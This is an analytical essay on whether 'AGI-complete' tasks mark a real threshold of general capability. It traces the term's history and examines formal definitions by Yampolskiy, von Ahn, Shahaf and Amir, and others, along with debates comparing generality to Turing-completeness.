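# Whether AGI-complete tasks mark a real threshold of general capability

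## What does it mean to call a task AGI-complete?

Researchers call a task AI-complete when they think that only a generally intelligent machine could do it, and that a machine able to do it could do more or less everything else. AGI-complete is a newer form of the term, after artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine with general capability, meaning competence across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. The inventor of the original term modelled it on a classification from computer science. Since the 1980s people have applied the label to translation, vision, driving, therapy and many other tasks. It is uncertain whether these tasks share some structure that justifies the label, or whether people have applied it to whatever looked hardest at the time.

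### Where the label comes from

The term "AI-complete" is attributed to Fanya Montalvo on the basis of a footnote in Mallery (1988), *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, a review of attempts to model political decisions on computers. Mallery called understanding natural language AI-complete and said Montalvo had coined the word by analogy with NP-completeness. Mallery described such a problem as being as hard as "making computers as intelligent as people". Montalvo is a Mexican computer scientist who earned a doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 1976 and later worked at MIT, according to Wikipedia's *Fanya Montalvo*.

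Mallery saw reason to continue despite the label, which applied to the unrestricted task. The full solution might be distant, but a 1980s machine could handle a restricted version. RELATUS, a program Mallery had written with a colleague, had already worked through more than a hundred pages of accounts by people playing prisoner's dilemma games, as long as the English was "literal and explicit".

The term *AI-complete* reached a wider public through the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (Yampolskiy, 2012) reprints the 1991 entry, according to which solving an AI-complete problem "presupposes a solution to the 'strong AI problem'", meaning the creation of a human-level intelligence. The entry's two examples are a system that sees as well as a human and one that understands and speaks a language as well as a human. It adds that both might look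 like self-contained modules, but that all attempts so far had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" they seemed to need. The 1993 and 1996 versions and the one now online kept that sentence and changed only the year in it, which is now 2003. The evidence offered was therefore a record of failed attempts, which shows that nobody had found a narrow method but is much weaker evidence that none exists. Language models have since learned to translate and to describe pictures.

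The term spread quickly among academics, who used it loosely. Yampolskiy's list of candidates includes commonsense planning, telling apart the senses of an ambiguous word, dreaming, and managing changes to biomedical ontologies. Yampolskiy and others have proposed formal definitions, but everyday usage doesn't follow them. According to the glossary on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI, people mostly use the term to convey how difficult a problem feels.

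Product builders adopted the term as "AGI-hard". Latent Space's *What is AGI-hard* (2022), written for software engineers, borrowed the phrase from a Twitter exchange about self-driving cars and recommended it as a way to end arguments about what AI would soon do. Its leading example was a language-learning app built on GPT-3. The app kept going at full speed with a learner whose Chinese was rusty and halting, where a human tutor would have noticed and slowed down. If noticing takes a theory of mind, and theory of mind is AGI-hard, then a tutor that adjusts to its pupil is not a viable product. The essay also counted matching a human therapist as AGI-hard. A footnote adds that turning a written work ticket into code "feels like it is AGI-hard: but why?", a question the essay leaves open.

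### What the analogy borrows

NP is a class of yes-or-no problems in which, whenever the answer is yes, there is a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. Suppose a salesman asks whether any round trip through fifty cities is shorter than 5,000 kilometres. Finding such a trip may take a very long search, but anyone who has one can check it by adding up the distances. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it. A reduction is a procedure that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that a solver for the second also solves the first. The procedure has to be quick, because otherwise it could solve the first problem on its own. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Mathematicians have used reductions to prove that thousands of problems are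 NP-complete.

Most of this was lost when the idea was applied to AI. Theorists defined NP before they asked which problems were complete for it, but there was no agreed class of "AI problems" when the Jargon File entry appeared. The entry also gave no reduction, such as a method for turning any conversation into a picture so that a vision system could respond to it. Yampolskiy does require reductions, and he uses that requirement to rule out chess, arguing that a starting position on a standard board can encode far too little information to represent every question one might ask a person.

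The analogy with NP-completeness is also less discouraging than its users suppose. Completeness shows that an efficient method for one problem would yield efficient methods for all the others, but not whether any such method exists. It also concerns every instance of a problem, including the hardest. *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, recalls a famous 1979 textbook cartoon whose moral was that you may give up once you have shown a problem to be NP-complete. Good software now solves or approximates many practical instances, and the post calls NP-completeness "a starting point to try other approaches". Latent Space had drawn the older moral from the analogy, calling it "finality". Even if tutoring were proved AGI-complete, a narrow program could still serve most pupils well.

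### Three claims in one word

People who use the label may be asserting any of three things, and they seldom say which.

The necessity claim is that a given task cannot be done without general capability. This is what "presupposes" means in the Jargon File. Mallery quotes a version of the claim about translation from Lytinen's 1984 dissertation. Lytinen held that one must know how to represent every sort of thing that texts can be about before designing a foolproof language system.

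The equivalence claim is that a system able to do one AGI-complete task can do the others with little extra work. This is the part modeled on NP-completeness, and it makes the label exciting to researchers because solving vision would then largely solve the other tasks too.

The threshold claim is that a system reaches general capability at a definite point, and that this capability is not only a matter of degree. Latent Space expresses this as "a clear line in the sand".

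The encyclopedia article that did most to make the term respectable, Shapiro's *Artificial Intelligence*, combines the claim that a task requires general intelligence with the claim that solving it would be sufficient to produce general intelligence. It defines an area as AI-complete if solving it is equivalent to producing a generally intelligent program, but its arguments for individual areas don't all support both claims. Robots have to cope with new circumstances, so they must be able to solve problems and learn, which is an argument for necessity. The ultimate learning machine would go on to acquire general intelligence, which is an argument for sufficiency, but only after further learning. For vision, Shapiro asserts both claims on the condition that "we take 'interpreting' broadly enough", and a broad enough reading would make almost any task AI-complete. The argument about language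 is the most substantial. Virtually all human knowledge is expressible in language, and understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system. The last step is weak, because a reader can follow a novel about a surgeon without being able to operate.

Similarly, LessWrong's entry defines the term by equivalence but says translation qualifies because it seems to require broad general knowledge. That reason supports, at most, the claim that translation requires general intelligence.

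Translating a novel to a publishable standard can show that the three claims are independent.

Suppose necessity holds, so that only a system with wide competence can translate a novel well. The translator has to catch a joke about tax law, a botched recipe, and a lie in chapter two that the reader should see through only in chapter thirty. Equivalence may still fail, because each trade requires years of specialized training as well as general capability. Literary translators are generally capable people, yet few could take over a therapist's practice next week. The threshold claim may also fail if wide competence comes in degrees and translations improve gradually as it grows.

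Now suppose that only equivalence holds. A system learns to translate novels from a huge collection of parallel texts, and with slight adjustment the same collection also makes it a passable tutor and therapist. Learning one task on the list therefore brings the others with little extra work. But the system fails at anything unlike its training material, so none of these tasks required general capability. It also improved at all of them gradually.

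There could also be a real threshold that has nothing to do with translation, which would then be a poor way of finding it. Suppose systems become general when they gain the ability to pick up any new task from a description, an ability they previously lacked entirely. A narrow program might translate novels beautifully without crossing that threshold, which would refute necessity, and its skill might not carry over to anything else, which would refute equivalence.

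### Found lines, chosen lines and relative ones

Public argument now centers on the threshold claim rather than the other two. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, argues that AGI is a "fuzzy cloud" of a concept with no single point of arrival. Because the abilities of current systems are so uneven, Toner argues, they may satisfy one definition long before another. Serious people had announced AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. This disagreement is good evidence that people don't share a threshold, but one could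 still exist, since people can argue for a long time about a real boundary they have no way to detect.

A structural threshold is a boundary fixed by the things themselves, which would exist however people classified them. The boiling point of water is an example. At sea level, the temperature of heated water rises to 100 degrees Celsius and stays there while the water turns to steam. The number 100 is a convention of the Celsius scale, but an observer who used a different thermometer, or measured density instead of temperature, would find the boundary at the same point.

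The legal age of majority is a conceptual threshold. When England lowered it from 21 to 18 in 1970, the legal standing of nineteen-year-olds changed overnight, but nothing else about them did. The threshold has large consequences, and it isn't set at random, because maturity does grow with age. But maturity doesn't jump at eighteen, and legislators chose to put the threshold there.

For AI, a conceptual threshold would be a boundary that exists because people chose a list of tasks, a standard of success and a cut-off. Such choices are easy to miss. The online essay *AGI is Here* argues that generality is "a binary thing", and that a system is narrow if it can't do some computer task that a typical human can. Yet the essay grants that "typical" implies an unstated percentile, and suggests requiring the system to beat half of human participants. If the cut-off were raised to nine in ten, the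 same system may count as narrow instead of general, even though it hasn't changed.

A structural threshold should stay in roughly the same place when someone swaps some of the tasks for others or raises the standard for translations from readable to printable. Something about the problems or the systems should also explain the threshold, such as reductions linking the tasks to one another, or a single ability that all the tasks depend on and that systems either have or lack.

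An intermediate kind of boundary is real only relative to a type of system and a task distribution, meaning the set of tasks on which people judge a system and the weight each task carries. Boiling points are relative in a similar way. Nobody chose the temperature of around 70°C at which water boils on the summit of Everest, but that figure applies only once someone has specified the location. The type of system matters as much as the tasks do. Schoolchildren who are good at long division tend to be good at reading too, whereas a pocket calculator's skill at division doesn't indicate any other skill.

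*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that generality can only ever be relative. If "any task" really means any, it includes problems that no algorithm can solve, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop. If the class of tasks is small enough for success to be possible, then whether a system counts as general depends on which tasks were chosen, and the "universal problem solver" is merely competent within a bounded domain. This argument rules out literal universality, but the paper goes too far in concluding that the restricted notion is conceptually empty. A boiling point depends on pressure and is still a meaningful concept. A relative threshold would be informative to the extent that it stayed in much the same place across many reasonable choices of tasks.

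If AGI-complete tasks mark a structural threshold, four signs of it should be observable in how systems behave. First, performance should be correlated, so that systems that do well on one supposedly AGI-complete task also do well on the rest, by more than their size and training would explain. Second, skills should transfer, so that training on one such task improves performance on the others. Third, gains should be sudden, with many abilities appearing together at some point as systems grow, whereas a matter of degree would produce a steady climb. Fourth, the tasks should resist decomposition, so that nobody can produce a publishable translation of a novel by splitting the work into parts, giving each part to a narrow system, and combining the results. None of these signs is conclusive alone, because developers train most current systems on nearly everything at once, which could make their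 abilities rise together even without a threshold.

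## Can AGI-completeness be defined mathematically?

Correlated scores, transfer and sudden gains are indirect evidence. Computer scientists prove that a problem is NP-complete directly, by defining two problems exactly and finding a reduction between them, and the proof holds whatever machines people build later. A definition of AGI-completeness that worked the same way would settle the equivalence claim without experiments. Researchers have been trying to write one since 2003, and most of their difficulty has come from specifying which problems count as AI problems.

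### Hardness by agreement

In 2003, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues gave an exact definition of a hard AI problem in *CAPTCHA*. They were designing the distorted-word tests that websites use to keep out automated programs, and they wanted a guarantee that any program able to pass would also solve a problem that AI researchers had not yet solved. They defined an AI problem as a set of questions, a probability distribution over those questions, and a function that gives the right answers. Some share of humanity must be able to answer with more than a stated accuracy. The problem is hard if no current program reaches a stated accuracy within a stated running time, and "the AI community agrees it is hard to find such a solution".

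The condition about agreement means that whether a problem counts as hard depends on what researchers in the field believe at the time. Von Ahn and colleagues chose this deliberately. They pointed out that cryptographers also rely on shared opinion, since everyone assumed that factoring a 1024-bit number was infeasible although nobody had proved it. Their more fundamental reason was that, on a mechanistic view, the human brain is itself a program that passes the test, so nobody can prove that no program will. The same argument applies to every later definition. Theorists can hope to prove that NP-complete problems have no fast solution, but they can't hope for a similar proof about a task that people can do, because people are physical systems that already do it.

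The 2003 definition also has no notion of completeness, since a program that solves one hard problem need not help solve another. By the time the definition appeared, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had written a program that passed Yahoo's distorted-word test about 80 percent of the time. Von Ahn's group welcomed this as progress but noted that there was no formal proof that a program that passed the test could read words distorted in other ways.

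### A computer that can ask a person

Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, kept people in the definition but replaced expert opinion with a measure of how much human help a problem needs. They started with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and let it consult a person as an oracle. In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box that answers a certain kind of question in a single step. According to a University of Illinois description, the aim of Amir's project is a foundational theory that relates the fundamental problems of AI to one another by the effort each requires from the computer and from the human.

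The complexity of a problem then becomes a pair of quantities, which Crouser, Franklin and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Theoretical Techniques for Measuring the Use of Human Effort*, describe as the number of questions for the human and the number of steps for the machine. Crouser, Ottley and Chang (2013), in *Balancing Human and Machine Contributions in Human Computation Systems*, retell an example from Shahaf and Amir. Each sample in a pile has a number attached, and its correct label is 1 if that number is above some unknown cut-off and 0 if it is below. A person can label any sample correctly, but slowly. A machine alone can sort the samples but can only guess the cut-off. If they work together, the machine sorts the pile and asks the person to label the middle sample. If the answer is 1, everything above it must also be 1. The machine then asks about the middle of the half that remains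 unlabeled, and by repeating this it can label a thousand samples with about ten human answers instead of a thousand.

The result depends on how you model the person. As Yampolskiy recounts, Shahaf and Amir offered several versions: a human who answers instantly, one whose answers take time, one who is right only with some probability, and one who does better when paid. Memory also matters. In a Turing test of n sentences, a machine consulting a person who remembers the conversation only has to pass on each new sentence. If the person forgets, the machine must resend the whole conversation at every turn, so its work grows with the square of n. Crouser and colleagues add that real people get tired and bored, and that they ask questions back, which an oracle can't do.

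This way of counting is useful for designing systems in which people and computers share the work, but as a definition of AI-completeness it runs into the brain argument again. The complexity of a problem is the least work that any correct algorithm needs to solve it, including algorithms nobody has found yet. If a program can do what a brain does, then one of those algorithms simulates a human instead of consulting one. The simulation might be extremely slow, but complexity theory ignores constant factors, so the human share of the work falls to zero for every problem. Counting only known algorithms avoids this, but then the measure depends on the date, as the 2003 definition does.

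Demasi, Szwarcfiter and Cruz (2010) explicitly tied the idea to AGI in *A Theoretical Framework to Formalize AGI-Hard Problems*. In Yampolskiy's summary of their scheme, AGI-bound problems require human-level intelligence, AGI-hard problems are at least as hard as any AGI-bound problem, and the rest are of no interest to AGI researchers. But to classify translation, the example in their abstract, as AGI-bound, we would already have to know that nothing short of human-level intelligence can translate, and people disagree about that.

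### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy's 2012 paper comes closest to imitating NP-completeness. Its human oracle is a function that takes in one string of data and returns another. In the version named HumanBest, the oracle can compute anything that any human mind can compute, so it pools the skills of every surgeon, chess master and native speaker. HumanAverage returns the average decision of all human minds instead. An AI problem is one that the human oracle can solve, and the paper builds its classes on that:

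- A problem is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and a polynomial-time algorithm can convert every AI problem into it.
- A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to it in polynomial time. It doesn't have to be an AI problem itself.
- A problem is AI-easy if a computer could solve it in polynomial time with the help of an oracle for some AI problem.

Polynomial time, the usual way to formalize "quick", means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The word "easy" is a little misleading, because every AI problem is AI-easy. A computer with an oracle for that problem can solve it with a single query.

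The first problem Yampolskiy proves AI-complete is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to converse so well that a judge can't tell it from a person. The test is an AI problem because humans can, by definition, hold a human-like conversation. Every AI problem has an input string and an output string, so the judge can ask the input as a question and treat the output as the expected answer. Copying out a question takes hardly any time, so every AI problem converts into the Turing test in polynomial time.

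Yampolskiy adds a problem to the list if an instance of it can encode any question a judge might ask and the solution to that instance would serve as the reply. Question answering qualifies because a program could turn each of the judge's remarks into a question, pass it to a perfect question-answerer, and send back the answer. This works only if the questions can include information from earlier in the conversation. Machines such as IBM's Watson, which had just beaten human champions at the quiz show Jeopardy, could already answer isolated questions. Speech understanding qualifies because text-to-speech software can read a written question aloud to a system that understands speech.

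Chess fails because the board is too small to encode most questions a judge would ask. Each of its 64 squares is either empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so an arrangement of pieces carries at most about 237 bits, or some thirty characters of plain text.

Programming passes the check, but Yampolskiy classes it as AI-hard, not AI-complete. It passes because, for any remark S, one can set the assignment "write a program that responds to S as an average person would", run the result, and so pass a Turing test. Programming isn't itself an AI problem because it includes assignments no human is known to be able to complete. Yampolskiy's example is writing a program that passes the Turing test, which would no longer qualify if a team of humans succeeded. A permanent example is writing a program that decides whether any given program will ever stop, which is impossible. But if programming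 includes impossible assignments, no system could ever solve all of it, and the AI-hard label tells us very little about the programming people are paid to do.

### What is wrong with the proof

Converting other AI problems into the Turing test is trivial, because the judge may ask anything and the test therefore already contains them all. This alone is not a serious fault. Complexity theory has a similar problem, which is to determine whether any short piece of evidence will make a given program answer "yes" within a given number of steps, and it is NP-complete almost by definition. NP-completeness became interesting because Richard Karp's 1972 paper, which Yampolskiy takes as a model, connected 21 problems that look nothing like one another, about routes, schedules and packing. Yampolskiy's reductions connect problems that are much more alike. A typed conversation, a series of questions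 with memory, and the same questions read aloud are one task in three formats. None of the reductions connects language to driving, or to planning a dinner for people who dislike each other.

Translation shows how hard the missing reductions are to find. Yampolskiy lists it as a strong candidate, and a text can contain any question a judge might ask. But the translator would only translate the question into French, not answer it.

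The proof also has a gap, because an AI problem has a right answer, while the Turing test only requires the examinee to pass for a person. If a judge describes a rare set of symptoms and asks for the diagnosis, a human could plausibly reply that they don't know. A machine that avoided every specialist question this way might pass the test and still be no help with the medical problem supposedly converted into it. The gap is widest for HumanBest, which uses the best expert's answer to each question. It mostly closes under HumanAverage, but only because AI problems are then defined by what the average person can do, and a different group of people would give a different class. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) recasts the test as a formal exchange in which a questioner gradually becomes convinced. This makes the procedure more precise, but the questioner could still be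 convinced without getting a correct diagnosis.

The most damaging objection is that requiring a polynomial-time conversion rules out no AI problem. A person who read 250 words a minute, sixteen hours a day, for eighty years would get through about seven billion words. Nobody can answer a question longer than that, so the questions that people can answer form a finite set. A table of all their answers therefore exists, and a program that looks up answers in it runs in polynomial time. Yampolskiy allows the conversion to be a Turing reduction, which may consult the solver many times or not at all. A reduction that contains the table never needs the solver, so every AI problem counts as AI-complete, including the addition of two small numbers and, once again, chess.

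No one could build such a table, so it doesn't make conversation easy. Even if questions were limited to 200 characters, using only letters and spaces, there would be about 10^286 of them, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Polynomial time is a poor measure here because it describes how running time grows as inputs get longer without limit, and human questions have a limited length. Von Ahn's group made a similar point in 2003, remarking that their AI problems, unlike factoring, do not deal with asymptotics.

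The definition could instead assume a person with unlimited time and paper. Crouser and colleagues observe that someone with enough pencils could carry out any computer program by hand, so AI problems would include everything computable. None of them would be complete, because theorists have proved that for any computable problem, there are others that take so much longer to solve that they can't be quickly converted into it. Yampolskiy tries to keep this power out of the oracle by letting a computer help the human only with formats, for instance by playing a video that arrives as a string of bits. The human then still has human limits, which is why the set is finite.

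The table is an extreme case of a reduction that solves the problem itself. Philosophers have argued about whether a waterfall plays chess, because someone could in principle write a codebook that matches states of the water to positions and good moves. A complexity theorist will ask how hard the codebook is to produce. Its author has to work out all the chess, and the codebook would be just as useful without the waterfall. A reduction is informative only if it is too weak to solve the problems it connects. Polynomial-time reductions suit NP-complete problems because no known polynomial-time procedure solves them.

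*CAPTCHA* contains a reduction that meets this standard. Suppose a program can tell whether one picture is a distorted copy of another. To find the original of a distorted picture, von Ahn and colleagues run the program on every picture in the collection and pick at random among the matches it reports. A beginner could write the added loop, and the program still does all the visual recognition. They also proved that if the program passes its test with probability η and the collection holds N pictures, the new procedure is right with probability at least η / (1 + 2N(1 − η)). With a thousand pictures, a pass rate of 99.9 percent guarantees the right original about a third of the time, and a pass rate of 90 percent guarantees it less than half a percent of the time. The guaranteed accuracy can therefore drop sharply even when the two visual tasks are closely related.

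AI researchers have no agreed list of procedures too weak to count as intelligent. Yampolskiy treats text-to-speech as one, which seems fair. But if the connecting step may include a current language model, nearly every language task reduces to every other, and to chess as well, because that step can do the task alone.

### Generality relative to a set of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* drops the human oracle and treats generality as a relation, written AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). Whether a system A is an AGI depends on a family of tasks T, a distribution μ that gives each task its weight, a performance measure Π that scores the system from 0 to 1, and a budget B of computing power, memory, practice, time and tool use. A must satisfy nine axioms. The breadth axiom requires A to score at least θ on a task drawn from μ with probability at least 1 − δ. If θ is 0.8 and δ is 0.05, A must score at least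 0.8 on at least 95 percent of tasks by weight. Other axioms require that practice on some tasks raise A's average score on new ones, and that if A can do two tasks separately, it can usually do them in combination without a huge increase in the resources it uses.

The paper first proves that a system can be an AGI under one distribution and not under another. It assumes only that the system does better on some task than on some other. The proof puts all the weight first on the better task, then on the worse one. This shows that the verdict can change, but nobody would call a system general for doing well on one task, and the theorem doesn't show that two broad and sensible distributions would ever give different verdicts. The proof also takes for granted that the remaining axioms hold in the one-task case. It sets their thresholds between the two scores, although the transfer axiom concerns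 the difference between scores before and after practice. The paper also proves, correctly, that a system's worst average over all possible distributions on a finite list of tasks equals its score on its worst task. Requiring generality under all distributions therefore amounts to requiring competence at every task on the list.

These results rest on the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. For example, suppose a hidden rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of four inputs, and a learner has seen the values for three of them. Two rules fit those values, one giving 0 for the fourth input and the other giving 1. If every rule is equally likely, no method of guessing does better than a coin flip. A learner can do better only if some rules are more likely than others and it happens to favor the more likely ones.

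*The Relativity of AGI* concludes that "general learning" has no meaning apart from a distribution of tasks. That is right, but the theorem averages uniformly over all possible rules, and almost none of them have any pattern. With ten-bit inputs, there are 2^1024 possible rules, and fewer than 2^100 of them have a description shorter than 100 bits. The tasks people care about have a lot of pattern, and the theorem allows a single method to be good at all of them. It rules out a threshold that holds over every conceivable task, which few people have proposed.

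The paper's fragility result uses "cliff sets", groups of tasks that a system fails and that a slight change in the distribution can give more weight. If a share η of the total weight moves onto any task the system fails, and η is larger than the tolerated failure rate δ, the breadth axiom no longer holds. The proof therefore needs a change larger than δ, although the paper describes the result as non-invariance under "arbitrarily small" changes. If the tolerance is 5 percent and the system never fails under the original distribution, more than 5 percent of the weight has to move before the axiom fails.

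Small changes in the weights matter for a system close to the limit. If it already fails 4.9 percent of the time, moving just over a tenth of a percent of the weight is enough to push it over the limit. This happens because there is a pass mark, just as one mark can decide the result for an exam candidate near the pass line. The average score changes little, because scores run from 0 to 1 and moving a share η of the weight can change the average by at most η. The verdict therefore flips while the underlying competence hardly changes, which is how a conceptual threshold behaves. But the theorem would hold for any pass mark on any quantity, so it can't show whether general capability also has a structural threshold somewhere else.

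A further theorem, on bounded transfer, is less relevant than its name suggests. It bounds the expected gap between a system's average score on n practice tasks, drawn independently from μ, and its true average under μ. The gap is at most √(2I/n), where I is the amount of information that the system's final state carries about its practice tasks. If I is 50 units and n is 10,000, the expected gap is at most 0.1. This limits how much memorizing the practice tasks can inflate the system's score, but not how much practice in translation helps with therapy, because every task comes from one distribution. The paper also infers that when I is small, measured gains can't reliably certify large real ones. The inequality implies the opposite, since a small I keeps the measured and true averages close.

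The robustness theorem has a narrower flaw. It is meant to show that no system withstands every disturbance, but the last step of the proof works only if the tolerated failure rate is zero.

Only the paper's notation remains useful. Anyone who claims that a task is AGI-complete should specify T, μ, Π and B, and most of the arguments over the label would be shorter if people did.

### Reductions that carry a cost

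A workable definition would need reductions between tasks that really differ, and a limit on what the reduction itself may do. AI lacks the groundwork for this. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues say that AI has no framework for varying tasks methodically, the way an aeronautical engineer can vary wind speed and assess its effect on an airplane's stability.

Robotics shows on a small scale what a mathematical definition might look like. In *Towards a Framework for Comparing the Complexity of Robotic Tasks*, Ho, Farid and Majumdar (2022) say that task 1 reduces to task 2 if translators can turn every successful controller for task 2 into a successful controller for task 1. An encoder converts what the robot observes in task 1 into an observation like those in task 2, the controller picks an action, and a decoder converts the action back. For example, if a robot can always find its way to a goal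 at the northern edge of a map, it can also reach one at the eastern edge. The encoder rotates the map by a quarter turn and the decoder rotates the chosen direction back, leaving obstacle avoidance entirely to the controller.

Most pairs of tasks won't match so neatly, so Ho and colleagues also define a relative complexity between 0 and 1. It is the share of the full score on task 1 that is still missing after the best available translators adapt the least helpful successful controller for task 2. For a cart with a pole attached, they estimated that balancing the pole upright had a relative complexity of about 0.8 with respect to letting it hang, so a controller for the hanging pole recovered only around a fifth of the balancing score. In the opposite direction, the figure was close to 0. Upright balancing is therefore the harder task by a measure that doesn't depend on what people find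 difficult.

The figures depend on the choice of translators. When the researchers restricted the decoder to a single linear layer, even the hanging task no longer reduced to the upright one. Stronger translators can only lower the relative complexity, and a strong enough pair could do the task without using the controller's skill, which is the same problem as in the codebook and waterfall examples. The method also needs working controllers for both tasks, and computing the estimate took longer than learning either task.

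One repair is to count the training examples the reduction itself requires. For a given type of system, we can compare how many examples it needs to learn tutoring from scratch with how many more it needs if it can already translate novels. If the second number is a hundredth of the first, knowing how to translate makes tutoring much easier to learn, and if the two are equal, it doesn't help. This closes the loophole of a reduction that solves the whole task itself, because learning that reduction would take as many examples as learning the task from scratch. Ho and colleagues mention earlier research that measures the distance between learning tasks by how quickly a solution to one adapts to another, and they suggest basing future versions of their own measure on data efficiency.

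People could test the equivalence claim by measuring the resources needed to adapt a system from one task to another. If the tasks on the AGI-complete list form a real class, adapting a system between any two of them should take few resources in either direction, and adapting a chess system to any of them should take many. This difference should persist when the type of system or the standard of success changes. If the resources needed instead range evenly from few to many, the boundary of the class depends on where someone puts the cut-off. Because the robotic definition uses the word "every", a single narrow program that translated novels well but was no use as a starting point for tutoring would be enough to disprove the equivalence.

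Measuring how much extra work it takes to adapt a system from one task to another could support or refute the claim that the tasks are equivalent, but it wouldn't show whether either task requires general capability. Even if a good translator could become a good tutor with little extra work, a system with no general capability might still be able to translate a novel.

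## Does the theory of computation contain a threshold of generality?

Nobody has yet defined a convincing class of AGI-complete tasks, but mathematicians have known since the 1930s of a sharp boundary between limited and general computing systems. This boundary depends on which programs a system can run, regardless of their purpose. Some AI researchers believe that general intelligence has a boundary of the same kind, and they make an unusually explicit case for a threshold.

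### A boundary nobody chose

A system is Turing-complete if it can simulate every Turing machine, which means that with enough time and memory it can run any program that any computer can run. Almost all programming languages are Turing-complete. BlooP, a toy language that Douglas Hofstadter invented for the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, falls just short. It has arithmetic, memory and loops, but a program must fix the number of repetitions before a loop begins, so every BlooP program eventually stops.

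BlooP can sort lists and test whether numbers are prime, but no BlooP program can run all the others. If one could, a programmer could number all the BlooP programs that turn one number into another, then write a new BlooP program that takes a number n, runs program n on n, and adds 1 to the result. The new program would itself be one of the numbered programs, say number 5,000. Given the input 5,000, it would have to run itself and output a number 1 higher than its own output, which is impossible.

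Hofstadter's second language, FlooP, also allows loops that run until some condition holds. With that one change, it can express every program, including an interpreter for itself, although some FlooP programs never stop.

Turing-completeness passes the test for a structural threshold because different definitions of computation lead to the same boundary. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing described computation in very different ways, and their definitions turned out to cover exactly the same functions. Even very simple systems can reach this boundary. Rule 110, for example, is Turing-complete, yet it consists only of a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and a table with eight entries that gives each cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbors.

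Real machines have finite memory, so strictly speaking a laptop is Turing-complete only if someone keeps adding memory. A universal machine can run any program it is given, but it may start with none, just as a new laptop with no software can't play chess.

### General intelligence as all or nothing

AI safety writer Thane Ruthenis argued in 2023 that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, citing Turing-completeness as proof that an important capability can be all or nothing. Ruthenis also pointed to probability theory, where a few simple requirements for consistent reasoning allow only one set of rules, and suggested that there may likewise be only one way to be generally intelligent.

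The argument starts from the claim that people can imagine any mathematical object and can bundle complicated objects into simpler ones, treating a long run of chess moves as a strategy, or a mass of traders as a market. If mathematics can describe everything in the universe, then people can comprehend anything in it. Some systems are too big to hold in mind, but Ruthenis treats that as a limit of quantity, which people can ease with pen and paper.

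Ruthenis adds that an agent needs this ability because the world is much too large for it to represent in full. It must rely on simplified descriptions, which follow different rules at each level, as with a ball and its particles, or geopolitics and biology. Since the agent can't know in advance what the next level will be like, it has to be able to model anything.

When critics pressed the comparison with computers, Ruthenis said that a system needs a universal planner as well as universal modeling. The planner can use any model the system builds to pursue a goal. Suppose you have forgotten tic-tac-toe, and someone tells you the rules and gives you an hour to think before you play a machine that moves at random. You would probably win easily, and you would see from the rules that the center square is valuable before playing a single game in your head. By contrast, an animal that tries a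 new fruit learns at the same time what the fruit is and whether to eat it. On Ruthenis's account, a system without the universal planner might form a new concept but would have to learn how to use it by trial and error.

All three claims behind the label "AGI-complete" follow from this picture. Inventing a new field of mathematics requires the general algorithm, which is the necessity claim. A system with the algorithm could also do engineering or deceive people once it had learned the relevant facts, which is close to the equivalence claim. The threshold is sharp because a system either has the algorithm or lacks it.

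The inference from modeling to comprehending is weak. A clerk who works through a weather simulation by hand may learn nothing about weather. One participant in the discussion also noted that people can reliably follow a program in conscious thought for only some tens of steps, so the universal system is at best a person with a notebook. Acting successfully in the world also requires less than Ruthenis says. Beetles manage it in a world much larger than their heads by modeling only a very small part of it.

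### Was the threshold crossed decades ago?

The most persistent critic in the discussion asked whether the jump was supposed to be in a system's architecture, its algorithm, or its knowledge. The critic agreed that architectures have a real threshold but placed it very low, because a system needs only a memory and a simple controller that reads from and writes to it. General-purpose computers met that condition decades ago, and many animals probably do too.

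General algorithms also exist. AIXI, a theoretical agent, considers every computable model of its surroundings and plans with all of them, so it has both halves that Ruthenis requires. Workable approximations of AIXI have not brought a leap in performance, and the critic inferred that most progress comes from more memory, better specialized methods and accumulated knowledge. Knowledge grows continuously, and the critic thought that language and culture alone could explain the human lead over other animals.

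Ruthenis replied that the general algorithm is useful only to a system that already has a rich model of the world. In that case, the small neural networks of the 1990s would have gained nothing from it, so the absence of an early leap proves little. Ruthenis also argued that culture was not a rival explanation, because only a mind with the general algorithm could learn from a description of something it had never encountered. The critic thought other animals formed abstractions too but had no language for sharing them. Both agreed that they needed mathematical models and experiments to get any further.

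Ruthenis's reply concedes a lot, because if the algorithm does nothing without a large stock of knowledge, then what a system can do depends on a quantity that grows gradually. Ruthenis also allowed that the algorithm might at first have too little computing power to affect behavior, much as modern humans lived as hunter-gatherers for many thousands of years before they built civilizations. From outside, a weak general system would then look like an advanced narrow one. Such a threshold is compatible with steady progress on every test, so the claim that it exists is hard to refute and predicts little.

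Another critic accepted that universality is binary but expected no jump. The abilities that produce it, such as the breadth of a system's rules of thumb, could rise smoothly until they passed the required level, and the critic thought language models might already have passed it. Ruthenis answered that universality would let a system sustain its own progress by building new ideas on its earlier ones, without waiting for experiments. The critic pointed out that AI progress already has a feedback loop, since better AI helps researchers build better AI, and saw no reason for the new loop to be much stronger. Ruthenis thought it would be, because existing data may contain the answers to many scientific questions, and thinking is faster than experimenting.

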